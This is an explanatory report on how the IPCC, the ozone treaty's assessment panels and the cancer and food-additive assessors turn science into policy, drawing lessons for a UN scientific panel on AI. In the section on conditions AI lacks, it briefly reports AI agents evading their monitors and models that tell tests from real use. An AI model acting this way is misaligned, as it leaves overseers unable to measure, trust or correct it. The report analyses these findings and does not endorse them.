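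Governments had chosen both the report's subject and its aim, so Allen and colleagues could spell out what the aim implied without supplying one of their own. Critics of assessment bodies say that experts steer policy when they choose the subject, which the experts had not done here. Allen and colleagues compared emission pathways, which are model projections of how emissions might develop. Some of these pathways keep warming to 1.5 °C or exceed it only slightly for a time, and others keep it below 2 °C.

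| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | About 45% lower | About 25% lower |
| Net zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |
| Further decline of coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Insect species that lose over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | One per century | At least one per decade |

The first two rows are conditional findings, which show how fast emissions would have to fall if governments want to meet each limit. The other rows help a government decide whether the stricter limit is worth pursuing.

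The panel handled one value judgement especially well by letting governments choose how large a chance of exceeding 1.5 °C to accept. Total warming depends largely on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit, so the panel could estimate a remaining "carbon budget". The report gave two figures, 580 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C and 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance. At the emission rate of the time, about 42 billion tonnes a year, these budgets would last about 14 and 10 years. The panel also warned that uncertainty about how the climate responds could change the budgets by 400 billion tonnes in either direction.

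The pathways describe the whole world and do not assign cuts to countries, which was the question governments found hardest. The report also does not assess the total cost of reaching 1.5 °C, citing limited research, but it found that avoiding an additional tonne of emissions would cost roughly three to four times more than for 2 °C. A government could learn from the report how fast emissions would have to fall, but it needed more evidence to judge whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

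### Choices inside the models

Pathways depend on which technologies modellers allow, how much they assume each will cost and how quickly they assume it will spread. Modellers make these choices long before the IPCC assesses the pathways. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relationship between science and politics, argued in 2018 that pathways can help create the futures they describe by making some policies seem natural and others unthinkable. Their main case was the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

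The 1.5 °C report supports their concern. Every pathway that kept warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot relied on such removal, totalling roughly 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. One method is to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. Some pathways remove up to 8 billion tonnes a year this way by 2050, but the report puts the method's potential at no more than 5 billion. A minister who saw only the temperature at the end of such a pathway might conclude that slower cuts today were safe, without noticing that the result depended on using a technology at an implausible scale.

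The institution's answer, given by IPCC chair Jim Skea, is that "There are only published scenarios assessed by IPCC", according to PINA, a Pacific news service. He said the IPCC decided nearly 20 years ago not to develop scenarios, and that its next assessment will draw on several databases without endorsing any one of them. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects the IPCC of designing scenarios to suit a policy, but a weaker one to Beck and Mahony, because a choice that most modellers make will still appear in the assessment, and IPCC authors decide which pathways to highlight.

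The 2018 report itself contained a better reply. It highlighted four pathways that differed widely in energy use, land use and carbon dioxide removal, and stated that these "do not indicate requirements". It also noted that some pathways make no use of burning plants for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide. Governments could therefore see several routes to the same aim. This is close to what Pielke's honest broker does, though it works only if the research contains enough different routes.

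### Approval line by line

Scientists write the long chapters of an IPCC report, but governments approve the short summary line by line, in a meeting with the authors. For the 1.5 °C report, the authors went through three drafts and 42,000 comments before delegates met in Incheon, South Korea, according to Deceleration's *In-depth*. The authors then updated the chapters to be consistent with the approved summary.

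The main benefit is acceptance by governments. *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action*, a Science Business opinion article, explains that governments feel a document they helped to write belongs to them and are more likely to act on it. A minister can also hardly dismiss a sentence as the work of activists if her own delegation agreed to it.

Governments sometimes demand cuts to a report's summary before they approve it. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the work on a chapter about international cooperation, complained in an open letter in 2014 that delegates had removed almost three quarters of the corresponding section of the summary. He wrote that any text that made a single government uncomfortable was at risk, because approval requires consensus. A more systematic study by Katharine Mach and colleagues in 2016 found that summaries usually grew during government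 review and approval, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent assessments. In the summary they followed closely, most of the changes came from authors before the final meeting. Politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them.

Mach and colleagues' result is therefore only partly reassuring. Governments rarely remove much of a summary, but they are most likely to cut passages where they disagree about what to do, and a warning often matters most there. The full chapters keep the evidence, but few ministers read them.

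Approval can take up little of the time needed to produce a report. The Incheon meeting lasted about a week, out of the two and a half years that the 1.5 °C report took. In 2022 the approval of a summary on cutting emissions overran and delayed the report's launch, according to Dialogue Earth's *Now or never to keep within 1.5C, reports IPCC*. Governments can cause much longer delays through their control of the schedule. In February 2025 they failed to agree when the seventh assessment should appear, at a meeting that ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reports that they failed again that autumn, two years into the process.

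The UN panel on AI avoids these delays, but it cannot tell a reluctant government that its own delegates agreed to the wording.

### "Welcome" or "note"

Even this kind of agreement does not oblige a government to endorse the findings. In December 2018, two months after Incheon, nearly 200 countries met in Katowice, Poland, for the annual UN climate conference. Most wanted to "welcome" the 1.5 °C report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference works by consensus, so the scientific committee could not adopt any text about the report and postponed the matter until the following year.

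The United States had not endorsed the report's findings, and the State Department said that to welcome the report "would denote endorsement", according to Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit 'welcome' scientific report*. Saudi Arabia's negotiator spoke of scientific gaps. Ruenna Haynes, a delegate from St Kitts and Nevis, found it ludicrous that countries could not welcome a report they had commissioned, according to EcoWatch's *U.S. Joins Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in Blocking Crucial Climate Report*.

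Carbon Brief's *COP24* (2018) records that governments eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it in later talks. This compromise avoided judging the findings. The invitation mattered more in practice than whether governments welcomed the report itself, because it let negotiators rely on the report if they wanted to.

ECIU's *COP24*, a commentary by a British climate group, took the refusal to welcome the report as proof that Saudi Arabia knew the science was right. This reasoning is weak, because the group would surely have counted a welcome as a success too. The dispute does show that asking for a report does not commit a government to its conclusions. Some governments had also changed between 2015 and 2018, and the United States had a new president.

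But such a refusal is at least public. Delegates had to take a position on the report, so everyone learned which four governments objected and could ask them why. At the Global Dialogue on AI, a government that dislikes the UN panel's findings can say nothing.

Some governments acted on the 1.5 °C report without waiting for Katowice. Within weeks of its publication, British ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change, their official adviser, whether the country's target for 2050 was still adequate. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament wrote that target into law in June 2019. The committee, a separate body with a mandate to recommend policy, turned the IPCC's conditional finding into advice for Britain, and elected politicians then made the decision.

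All four objecting countries later accepted a text that included the finding. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around the middle of the century, the same numbers as in the 2018 report. In 2022 the IPCC found that emissions would now have to fall to 48 per cent below their 2019 level by 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. The plans that governments had submitted were far weaker. Dialogue Earth reported that the world could warm by 2.8 °C by 2100 if governments did no more after 2030.

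## The ozone treaty: scientific reviews written into the law

Governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C of warming and then argued over whether to welcome it. Such an argument would matter less under the ozone treaty, because governments agreed in advance to base changes to its limits on expert assessments.

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift up to it and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Governments limited CFCs in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) and have tightened the treaty many times since.

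### From a review to a binding limit

Article 6 requires the member states, called parties, to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels then have a year to report. There are now three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers harm to people and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes and their costs.

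Article 2(9) lets the parties decide, "based on the assessments", to cut production or consumption of a listed substance further. These decisions, called adjustments, bind every party, including any that opposed them. They need no ratification by national parliaments and normally take effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

The parties must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries with special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other countries. If 100 of these developing countries and 50 others vote, for example, the 100 make up two-thirds but still need 26 of the other 50. Governments seem never to have needed this vote. Still, a country that wants to block a change knows that the others could outvote it, which they could not do to a government that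 objects to a sentence in an IPCC summary.

In London in 1990, for example, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. The 1991 scientific assessment then reported ozone losses at middle latitudes, which include most of Europe and North America, in spring and summer as well as winter. At their next major review, in Copenhagen, governments brought the date forward to 1996.

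| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 1991 | The panels report | The experts |
| By late May 1992 | The treaty's secretariat circulates proposals, at least six months before the meeting | Governments, which make the proposals |
| 23–25 November 1992 | The parties adopt the adjustment | Governments together |
| March 1993 | The UN notifies all parties | Nobody, because this step is automatic |
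| 22 September 1993 | The adjustment becomes binding | Nobody, because six months have passed |
| 1 January 1994 | CFC consumption may not exceed 25% of its 1986 level | Each government, through its own laws |
| 1 January 1996 | CFC consumption ends, apart from uses that the parties agree are essential | Each government, through its own laws |

Less than two years passed between the reports and a binding limit. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13* gives the date of the reports, and its *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) confirms that the adjustment bound all parties. Adjustments can take effect faster after adoption than this one did. Those of 1990 and 1995 each took effect about eight months after governments adopted them, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the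 Ozone Layer* (1990) and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

Adding a new substance to the treaty takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments adopted both an adjustment and an amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustment bound all parties from March 1991. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* states that "only the amendment needs to be approved". By the end of July 1993, only 65 parties had ratified the amendment, according to a foreword to the handbook reproduced on the legal website zakonpravo.kz.

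Governments choose the questions and make the decisions, but they do not edit the science. For the Scientific Assessment Panel's 2022 report, they set the terms of reference at a meeting in Rome in 2019 and could suggest experts from their countries. About 230 scientists from 30 countries then wrote and reviewed the text. In Geneva, 74 authors, reviewers and other experts approved the summary line by line. At the IPCC, government delegations do this. The panel therefore controls its wording, as the UN panel on AI does, but the governments that read its reports have a legal duty to hold a review.

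They have no duty to tighten anything. Under the treaty the parties "shall" assess the controls and "may" adjust them.

### Years gained and years lost

The Scientific Assessment Panel signals to governments mainly by calculating how a particular step would affect the ozone layer. Governments requested such calculations early on. A decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat called for an analysis of "the anticipated impact on the ozone layer of the revised control measures" that the parties adopted in London.

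To compare different gases, the panel adds up the chlorine and bromine in the upper atmosphere, counting bromine more heavily because it destroys ozone about 60 times as efficiently. It then estimates when the total will return to its 1980 level, which is a reference point, not a safe limit. The table gives results for the middle latitudes from the panel's tenth report, WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

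| Case | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|
| All human emissions of long-lived ozone-depleting substances stop in 2023 | About 16 years earlier |
| Emissions from using these substances as raw materials for other chemicals stop | Almost 4 years earlier |
| Emissions of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from treating traded goods stop | About 2 years earlier |
| Unexpected emissions of the gas CFC-11 in 2012–2019 | About 1 year later |
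| An extra million tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and equipment | Almost 4 years later |

These findings are conditional and include numbers. The 16 years are an upper limit, since nobody could really have stopped every leak from old refrigerators in 2023, and governments can judge the other options against it. Ending the methyl bromide emissions would bring recovery forward by two years, about an eighth of the maximum. The technology panel can advise on what other treatments would cost, and governments can then decide whether the earlier recovery is worth it. The UN panel's brief on AI agents described how aviation and nuclear power manage risk, but a reader could not compare those approaches in this way without an estimate of how much each would reduce the danger.

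The panel also calculated effects for gases that the treaty does not control. Emissions of dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, are growing. If they stay at their current level, they will keep global ozone about 1 Dobson unit lower than it would otherwise be, out of a normal total of roughly 300. Ending them would quickly reverse the loss. The panel did not propose adding dichloromethane to the treaty, but its findings give any government that wants to propose it the main scientific argument.

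Governments had also asked about cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The panel found that cooling the planet by 0.5 °C in 20 years this way would bring October ozone levels over Antarctica down to near their lowest of the 1990s, but it expressed no view on whether anyone should do it.

Governments may not act even when the panel gives them a clear number. The panel also gave the result for methyl bromide in earlier reports, yet production for treating traded goods has hardly changed in two decades. The numbers also depend on the models. The 2022 report put the return to the 1980 level six years later than the previous report did, mostly because a new method produced larger estimates of the gas still in old products. That shift is bigger than the effect of ending all emissions from raw materials. An official who compared only the dates might think the treaty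 was failing.

### A banned gas that stopped disappearing on schedule

CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam and still accounts for about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the ozone layer. Governments agreed to end production worldwide by 2010, and the production they reported was close to zero from 2006. After that, emissions should have fallen steadily and come only from the gas left in old foam and equipment, which scientists call banks.

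Emissions of CFC-11 rose instead, as Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found from air samples in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Most of the team worked for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which measures the gas at remote sites around the world. Its concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

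Scientists can calculate emissions from these measurements without asking any government what its factories produce. Yearly emissions must equal the amount the atmosphere destroys plus the change in the amount it contains. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere, which held roughly 6,000 gigagrams of it between 2002 and 2012 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes), so about 104 gigagrams disappeared each year. But the total fell by only about 51 gigagrams a year (2.1 parts per trillion), so people must have been emitting about 53. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model and got 54. For 2014 to 2016, their model gave 67 gigagrams a year, an increase of 13 ± 5.

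The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, so the extra gas was probably entering the air in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of two other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. This correlation appeared only after 2012. Calculations of where the winds came from also pointed to eastern Asia.

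Montzka and colleagues then tested other explanations. Changes in upper-atmosphere winds might have slowed the breakdown of the gas or altered how it mixed. Their three-dimensional simulations suggested that such changes could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam could explain the rest only if it had begun leaking about twice as fast as 15 years earlier, which they thought improbable. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Publishing the rival explanations made the finding harder for governments to dismiss.

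| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise |
| 7 November 2017 | The journal *Nature* receives the paper by Montzka and colleagues |
| 16 May 2018 | *Nature* publishes it |
| November 2018 | The parties request a special report |
| May 2019 | A second team traces much of the increase to eastern China |
| November 2019 | Scientists show the parties early signs of a fall |
| Early 2021 | The Scientific Assessment Panel publishes its special report |

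About five years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its publication, but the parties made their decision less than six months after publication. The first delay was hard to avoid because an extra 13 gigagrams a year is only about 0.2 per cent of the CFC-11 already in the air, and it takes several years of careful measurement to distinguish such a small change from natural variation.

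Researchers published the finding in a journal, outside the four-year cycle. Governments had prepared for such cases in 1992, when *Decision IV/13* encouraged the panels to tell them of "any significant developments" that deserved their notice. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, the parties expressed "serious concern" about the emissions. They asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for a special report, the technology panel for an analysis of possible sources, and governments for relevant information by 1 March 2019. They also asked all parties to enforce the ban and report possible breaches. The decision names no country, although Montzka and colleagues had pointed to eastern Asia six months earlier. This probably made agreement easier, since no delegation had to accept blame.

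The second team, which included Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park, used stations in South Korea and Japan that lie downwind of eastern China. When a plume of polluted air passed, the stations recorded a short rise in CFC-11. The team ran wind models backwards to estimate where the gas had come from and how much had been released. The team could not identify the industry responsible from this study, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Evidence about the industry came from journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that says its investigations exposed widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers (EIA, 2021).

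In the special report, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) estimated the increase in emissions from eastern China at 7 ± 4 gigagrams a year, or 60 ± 40 per cent of the global increase. The panel delayed the report by a few months to include two new studies. Before it came out, Montzka and Park presented data to governments at their November 2019 meeting suggesting that emissions were falling. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat recorded that these data were preliminary and that the panel had not assessed them. An AI panel could also share early evidence with governments, provided that it labelled the evidence as clearly.

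As early signs had suggested, global emissions fell by about 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008 to 2012 level. Eastern China contributed about 60 per cent of the decline. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the episode would delay the recovery of ozone by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

The timing suggests that the warning helped cause the fall in global emissions, which were still high in 2018 and dropped within about a year of the paper and the press reports. But enforcement may have begun before the paper came out. Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants "over the past several years", according to The Conversation (2019), and emissions in eastern China of CFC-12, which factories often make together with CFC-11, had already dropped in around 2016. Most likely, China was already acting against some producers and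 did much more once the emissions became public.

### Conditions that AI has and lacks

The signal was credible mainly because scientists could measure the gas independently. An instrument in Hawaii could detect it even if a factory owner hid production from inspectors. The scientists could also compare their measurements with the production figures that the treaty requires every government to report each year, and a mismatch was evidence that something was wrong.

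Independent measurement has gaps even under the ozone treaty. Scientists could trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China because monitoring stations happened to lie downwind, and few other regions have such stations. In its 2022 report, the panel could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had ended. Several satellite instruments that help scientists explain changes in the ozone layer will soon be retired, and the panel warned that those changes would be harder to explain if nobody replaced them.

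Measurement has also not been enough to deal with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from factories making a refrigerant. The treaty has covered it since a 2016 amendment. The Scientific Assessment Panel reported on it in September 2024 and again a year later. In 2023, emissions calculated from air measurements exceeded reported emissions by between 11,400 and 12,800 tonnes, according to *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), a summary on an industry website. The gap was about the same as the year before. Governments then asked for more information, and the technology panel (TEAP) replied in *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). Air measurements show that the reported total is wrong, but most countries have no monitoring stations nearby that could help identify which countries' figures are responsible.

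AI has much less independent measurement. Outsiders can test a model after a company releases it, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during training and testing inside OpenAI, a stage at which outsiders depend on what the company chooses to share. The International AI Safety Report also found in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a problem that doesn't arise when sampling a gas such as CFC-11. Even full access to a model would therefore not give results as reliable as NOAA's.

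AI, like CFCs, has few major producers. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, which removed an important opponent of stricter limits. The dozen or so AI companies with published safety frameworks are mostly American, so a small group of governments could reach most of the leading developers. But the CFC-11 violations came from small factories long after the large companies had left the market. Companies that let anyone download and modify their models may create a similar problem, because thousands of users can then remove the safeguards.

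Substitutes made the ozone limits affordable. Most were not ready in 1987, but according to the panel's 2022 report, the treaty's controls stimulated their development, first of hydrochlorofluorocarbons and then of hydrofluorocarbons. Hydrofluorocarbons do little harm to ozone but warm the climate, so governments later had to limit them. Rich countries also pay into a fund that covers the agreed extra costs of developing countries. Nobody has a substitute for AI in general, but a company can replace a dangerous practice with a safer one, such as testing agents on a network with no route to the internet. Governments still have little evidence of how well such safeguards work, so they cannot be as confident in them as they became in new refrigerants.

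The most important condition AI lacks is a set of agreed controls. Montzka and colleagues could report that new production of the gas was inconsistent with the treaty without recommending anything, because governments had already decided that production should be zero. When the UN panel reports that AI agents evaded their monitors, there is no international limit on such evasion, so each government still has to decide how much it will accept. Governments could promise to review AI rules every few years using the panel's reports, as Article 6 requires for ozone, but they would first need common rules to review.

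## Cancer hazard and food additive assessments: ratings that others turn into rules

Under the ozone treaty, governments must review their limits after the experts report, but they still decide whether to change them. California's cancer warning law, which voters passed, has no such step. Businesses must warn people about chemicals on an official list, and a rating from the International Agency for Research on Cancer can put a chemical on that list. The agency itself makes no rules and gives no advice on regulation.

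The process for food additives is more typical. An expert committee calculates how much of an additive people can safely consume, and a separate body of governments adopts the standards.

### How IARC sorts substances

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), founded in 1965, is the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO). It publishes monographs that assess whether particular chemicals, viruses, occupations such as painting, and other "agents" can cause cancer. For each volume, outside scientists meet in Lyon for about eight days and follow the rules in the preamble to the series (IARC, 2019).

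The scientists judge three kinds of evidence. They call evidence from studies of people "sufficient" if the studies show a link with cancer and rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. They call it "limited" if a causal link is credible but chance, bias or confounding could still explain the result. For example, farmers who spray a weedkiller may also handle other pesticides, which could be the real cause of their cancers. Evidence from animals is usually sufficient if the agent causes cancer in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence is about how an agent acts in the body, for instance whether it damages DNA. The scientists rate it strong, limited or inadequate.

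The rules then combine the three judgements into a group.

| Group | Meaning | Usual basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | Tobacco smoking |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence | Glyphosate, a weedkiller |
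| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three | Aspartame, a sweetener |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Usually none of them | Coffee |

For Group 2A, at least one of the judgements must involve people or human cells. Group 3 often means that scientists have not studied an agent enough, and it does not mean that the agent is safe.

Outsiders have more influence over this process than over the UN's AI panel. Anyone may nominate an agent for review, and about every five years an advisory group recommends which ones to take up. IARC can also choose an agent itself if a new hazard needs rapid evaluation. Scientists with a conflict of interest may contribute special knowledge but may not help write about the cancer data or take part in the rating. A similar rule would probably have let the Google DeepMind executive on the UN panel advise on its September brief without helping to decide its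 conclusions. When IARC's experts disagree substantially, the monograph may present the rival interpretations and show how much support each had.

The preamble gives no recommendations on regulation or legislation, which it calls the responsibility of governments and other organisations. But it states that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health". That is a small recommendation, much like Bengio's advice that policymakers pay attention to possible catastrophes. A government could comply just by finding out how many people the agent harms.

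### Hazard and risk

IARC defines a cancer hazard as an agent that can cause cancer. A cancer risk is the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC puts both tobacco smoking and processed meat in Group 1 because there is sufficient evidence that each can cause cancer. But a person who smokes every day runs a far greater risk than one who eats bacon every day.

A chemical can even be rated below a less dangerous one. Suppose that one chemical causes cancer in one in ten of the people exposed to it, but researchers have tested it only on rats. It might be in Group 2B. Another chemical, which causes cancer in one exposed person in 100,000, could be in Group 1 if large studies of workers had established the link. An official who used the groups to decide which chemical to restrict first would start with the less dangerous one.

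Until 2019 the official title of the series referred to "carcinogenic risks", which made this mistake easier. IARC then changed the word to "hazards".

The UN panel's brief on AI agents was also closer to identifying a hazard than to assessing a risk, because it did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control.

### From a dose in rats to a limit for people

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), run by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), also assesses how much of a substance is safe to consume. Its main output is the acceptable daily intake, which FAO/WHO's *Principles and Methods for the Risk Assessment of Chemicals in Food* defines as the amount a person can consume every day over a lifetime "without appreciable health risk".

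JECFA's *Aspartame*, the evaluation behind the present limit for the sweetener, starts from a dose that caused no toxic effect in rats, 4 grams per kilogram of body weight a day. GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific assessments, explains the next step, which is to divide by a safety margin of 100. By convention, this is 10 × 10. The first 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. The calculation is therefore:

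4,000 mg ÷ (10 × 10) = 40 mg per kilogram of body weight a day

A 70-kilogram adult could consume 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 milligrams, so the adult would reach the limit after 9 to 14 cans, and a 20-kilogram child after about three or four. The limit applies to daily intake over a lifetime, so going over it on one day is no cause for alarm.

Toxicology cannot show that 100 is the right factor. A committee willing to accept more risk might divide by 50 and allow 80 milligrams, and a more cautious one might divide by 1,000 and allow 4. The words "appreciable health risk" also leave open how small a risk must be before people should ignore it. The FAO/WHO glossary classes "acceptable risk" as a term of risk management, yet the scientists call their own number an "acceptable" intake. Using a standard factor makes the value judgement easier to defend, since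 JECFA does not choose a new factor to suit each manufacturer.

Choosing the starting dose also takes judgement. JECFA reported that rats on 4 grams or more grew less, had heavier kidneys and showed changes in the pancreas, while rats on 2 grams or less did not. It discounted some results as inconsistent between studies and presumably did not regard the others as toxic. Starting from 2 grams would have given a limit of 20 milligrams, or about 5 to 7 cans for the same adult. The US Food and Drug Administration set a limit of 50 milligrams, according to a European Commission document.

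Much of the evidence on aspartame came from unpublished reports submitted by the manufacturer, G. D. Searle. In 1977 JECFA was ready to set a limit but waited for an assurance that the data were valid. It set one in 1980 according to its later addendum, or in 1981 according to its technical specification *Aspartame* (2016). The UN's AI panel could similarly postpone a conclusion that rests on company evidence until someone had checked the data.

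JECFA's number is advice. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body with more than 170 member countries, adopts international food standards, such as how much of an additive a type of food may contain. Its delegates represent their governments, so they can weigh trade and consumers' wishes as well as the science. In 2012 they adopted limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes farm animals leaner, by only 69 votes to 67, even though JECFA had already calculated limits it considered safe. Codex standards do not bind governments directly, but under World Trade Organization rules a country that follows them has a strong defence if another country challenges its food laws.

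### Aspartame in 2023: a category and a number

IARC and JECFA both published assessments of aspartame on 14 July 2023. It was IARC's first evaluation of the sweetener and JECFA's third. *IARC's Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released (2023)*, their joint press release, gives both results.

| | IARC | JECFA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can aspartame cause cancer? | How much can people safely consume? |
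| Scope | Cancer only, from any kind of exposure | All health effects, from food and drink |
| Answer | Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic" | Up to 40 mg per kilogram a day, as before |
| Implication for a government | Better studies would be useful | No new reason to change the limit |

IARC found limited evidence that aspartame causes liver cancer in people, as well as limited evidence from animals and about possible mechanisms. Under its rules, only the human evidence was enough to put aspartame in Group 2B. JECFA called the evidence of an association with cancer in people "not convincing". The two judgements are compatible, because IARC describes the human evidence typical of Group 2B as limited but not convincing.

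Consumers might stop drinking diet soda if they saw only IARC's result, or miss the open question about liver cancer if they saw only JECFA's. Francesco Branca, a WHO director, combined the two findings, saying that safety was "not a major concern" at commonly used doses but that potential effects needed more and better studies. This is a good model for warning about a plausible harm because it tells people how worried to be now and what scientists still do not know.

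The International Sweeteners Association, a trade body, complained that Group 2B takes no account of intake and might confuse consumers, according to Ingredients Network. It pointed out that kimchi and other pickled vegetables are in the same group. Group 2B reflects only how strong the evidence is, so being listed there doesn't mean a substance should be avoided, and the comparison doesn't show that aspartame is as harmless as kimchi.

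### Glyphosate and California's Proposition 65

Californians passed Proposition 65 by ballot initiative in 1986. It requires companies to warn consumers about chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. It also requires the state to list certain substances that IARC has identified, whether or not state officials agree with IARC's reasoning. An agent in Group 2A or 2B qualifies only if the evidence in animals is sufficient, so the 2023 rating did not put aspartame on the list. Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, did qualify.

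| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | IARC places glyphosate in Group 2A |
| November 2015 | The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) finds it unlikely to pose a cancer hazard |
| July 2017 | California lists it |
| June 2020 | A federal district court permanently bars the state from requiring the warning |
| November 2023 | A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upholds that decision |
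| June 2026 | The US Supreme Court rules for Monsanto in a separate case about warnings |

EFSA, the EU's scientific adviser on food, disagreed with IARC about whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, so the difference between hazard and risk does not explain their dispute. They had considered different evidence. IARC relied on published studies, which are easier for outsiders to check, and included studies of commercial weedkillers with other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used companies' unpublished studies that IARC did not use. A government could reasonably ask its own scientists to compare the two assessments, but California's law did not require this. EU governments could weigh both before the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023.

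The listing also removed IARC's uncertainty. Inside Class Actions' *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement* (2023) explains that the state listed glyphosate because IARC had called it "probably carcinogenic". The law had only one category for it, a chemical known to cause cancer. Once a chemical is listed, a business need not warn if its product exposes people to less than a level that the state considers to carry no significant risk. But above that level, the wording of the warning does not distinguish a probable carcinogen from a proven one.

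Farm and business groups sued, arguing that the state violated their right to free speech by forcing them to make a misleading statement. Monsanto separately argued in the state courts that California had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to a foreign body. A state appeals court rejected that argument in 2018, so the listing itself survived. The free speech case succeeded in the Ninth Circuit by two votes to one, according to Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *National Ass'n of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the judges' objection to making sellers warn of a potential risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body". Kelley Drye's *Prop 65 Glyphosate Warnings Violate First Amendment Proscription Against Government-Compelled Speech* explains that they rejected every proposed wording and noted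 that California could spread its message in less burdensome ways.

California therefore spent years defending a warning that no company ever had to print. An automatic rule still has an advantage, because manufacturers cannot stop it by lobbying officials each time IARC publishes a rating. Voters made the value judgement once, in 1986, when they decided that people should know about carcinogens. The weakness was that the rating led directly to a required warning. If it had instead started a review by the state's own scientists with a fixed deadline, California could have considered EFSA's finding and still acted before 2020.

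The Supreme Court case began with John Durnell, who blamed his cancer on two decades of exposure to Roundup. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that on 25 June 2026 the Court ruled seven to two that federal pesticide law bars such claims when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved a label without a cancer warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had left Durnell "without a remedy", according to News From The States.

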